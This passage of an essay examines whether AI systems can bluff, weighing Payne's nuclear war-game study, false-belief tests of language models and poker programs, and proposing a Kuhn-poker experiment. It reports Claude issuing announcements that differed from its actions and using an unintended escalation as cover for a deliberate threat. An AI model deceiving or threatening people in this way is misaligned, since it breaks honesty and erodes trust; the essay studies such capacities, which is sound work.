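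The models' announcements and actions did differ, but there are reasons to doubt that the difference was always a bluff. One of Payne's appendices describes the announcements as communication within a turn, while another says that neither side saw the other's announcement until the next turn. If the second is right, a false announcement couldn't mislead the rival about the action that went with it, because the rival had already moved, so it could only affect the model's reputation. When Claude announced a nuclear alert and then threatened a full strategic strike, the reasoning that Payne quotes explains why it escalated but not why it had announced less.

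Payne says the models assessed their rivals' minds without being told to, but his prompts asked each model how well its rival predicted its moves and judged its credibility. Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was a tool, though the instructions had described one of the leaders as unpredictable and cunning. Payne warns that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings, and that newer models may behave differently.

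His most interesting evidence comes from accidents. The simulation sometimes replaced a model's action with a more aggressive one, and only that model learned that this was unintended. Claude used this difference in its written reasoning. It wrote that its rival didn't know about the accident and might take it for part of a plan, which would provide cover for a deliberate threat. Written reasoning doesn't always reveal what decided a choice, so it would be useful to know whether Claude would have made the same threat if its rival had been told.

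### Reasoning about false beliefs

To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists tell them stories in which someone misses an important event. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Children under about four usually say that Sally will look in the box, where the marble is. Older children say that she will look in the basket, where she believes it is.

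Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this general kind. To solve a task, a model had to answer all eight versions of it correctly. In some versions the character knew the truth, so a model couldn't succeed by always choosing the false belief. In results he published in 2024, GPT-4 solved 75 per cent of the tasks, about as many as six-year-old children.

Tomer Ullman had shown in 2023 that small changes to a story could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail at this. In one story, a bag contains popcorn but its label says "chocolate", and Sam, who has never seen the bag before, reads the label. The model correctly answered that Sam would believe it contained chocolate. Ullman then made the bag transparent so Sam could see the popcorn, but the model still said she would believe it was full of chocolate. It gave the same kind of answer in another version where Sam couldn't read.

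Ullman argued that failures like this should outweigh a good average score, because someone who understands why Sam is mistaken also understands why a transparent bag makes a difference. That seems right for changes that affect what a character can know. A model that fails only because a sentence is awkward may have a problem with language instead. People also get such questions wrong, although few adults would overlook the transparent bag.

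A bluffer also has to predict what people will do from what they believe, and it is possible to fail at this while knowing what they believe. In 2024 Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote short stories such as one about a shopper who picks up a sealed tube of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o could say whether the person in the story knew the hidden fact about 95 per cent of the time, but it correctly predicted what the person would do next only about half the time. It might say that the shopper didn't know about the mould and then predict that she would report it. A poker player with this weakness would know that you believed she had a king and still not expect you to fold.

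All these models are now old, and newer ones may have been trained on the published stories. A current model's perfect score on those stories would be poor evidence unless the model could also handle unpublished variations of them.

### Which bluffs can machines make?

Machines can make betting bluffs, and at poker they do it better than most people. They can also suspect them, since Pluribus calculates how likely a bet is to come from a weak hand. This is enough to choose a bet by its expected effects, given what the other player may do. A professional who memorises equilibrium frequencies and ignores her opponents' personalities is still guessing what they hold, and it would be strange to say that she can't think strategically about poker. Poker programs therefore meet the requirement if the argument against machines is only that a player must form a view of an opponent's hidden cards.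 Some good human play would fail a stricter test that required belief bluffs.

The evidence that machines make belief bluffs is much weaker. Cicero chose messages partly for their effects on particular people, and language models write fluently about what their rivals believe, but a learned trick could explain both.

Kuhn's game would make a good test, because the right frequencies are known and the experimenter can change what a player believes without changing the cards. A language model holding a jack could play against opponents who call with a queen one time in three. In some hands, the experimenter would tell the model that its opponent had glimpsed the jack. In others, the experimenter would tell it that the opponent had mistaken the jack for a king. A model that only makes betting bluffs would bet about as often in every case. One that makes belief bluffs should stop betting when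 the opponent knows about the jack and bet more when he thinks it is a king, because he will then fold his queen.

The experimenter would have to vary how the opponent came by his belief, using mirrors, marked cards and unreliable friends, so that the model couldn't rely on a familiar phrase. In 2024 Wentao Zhu and colleagues found that they could read from a language model's internal values whether a character in a story held a true or a false belief, and that altering those values changed the model's answers about beliefs. Researchers could then try to alter a model's internal values so that it treated its opponent as believing "jack" instead of "king". If it stopped betting although its cards and instructions were the same, that would be strong evidence that it had been bluffing because of what it took the opponent to believe.
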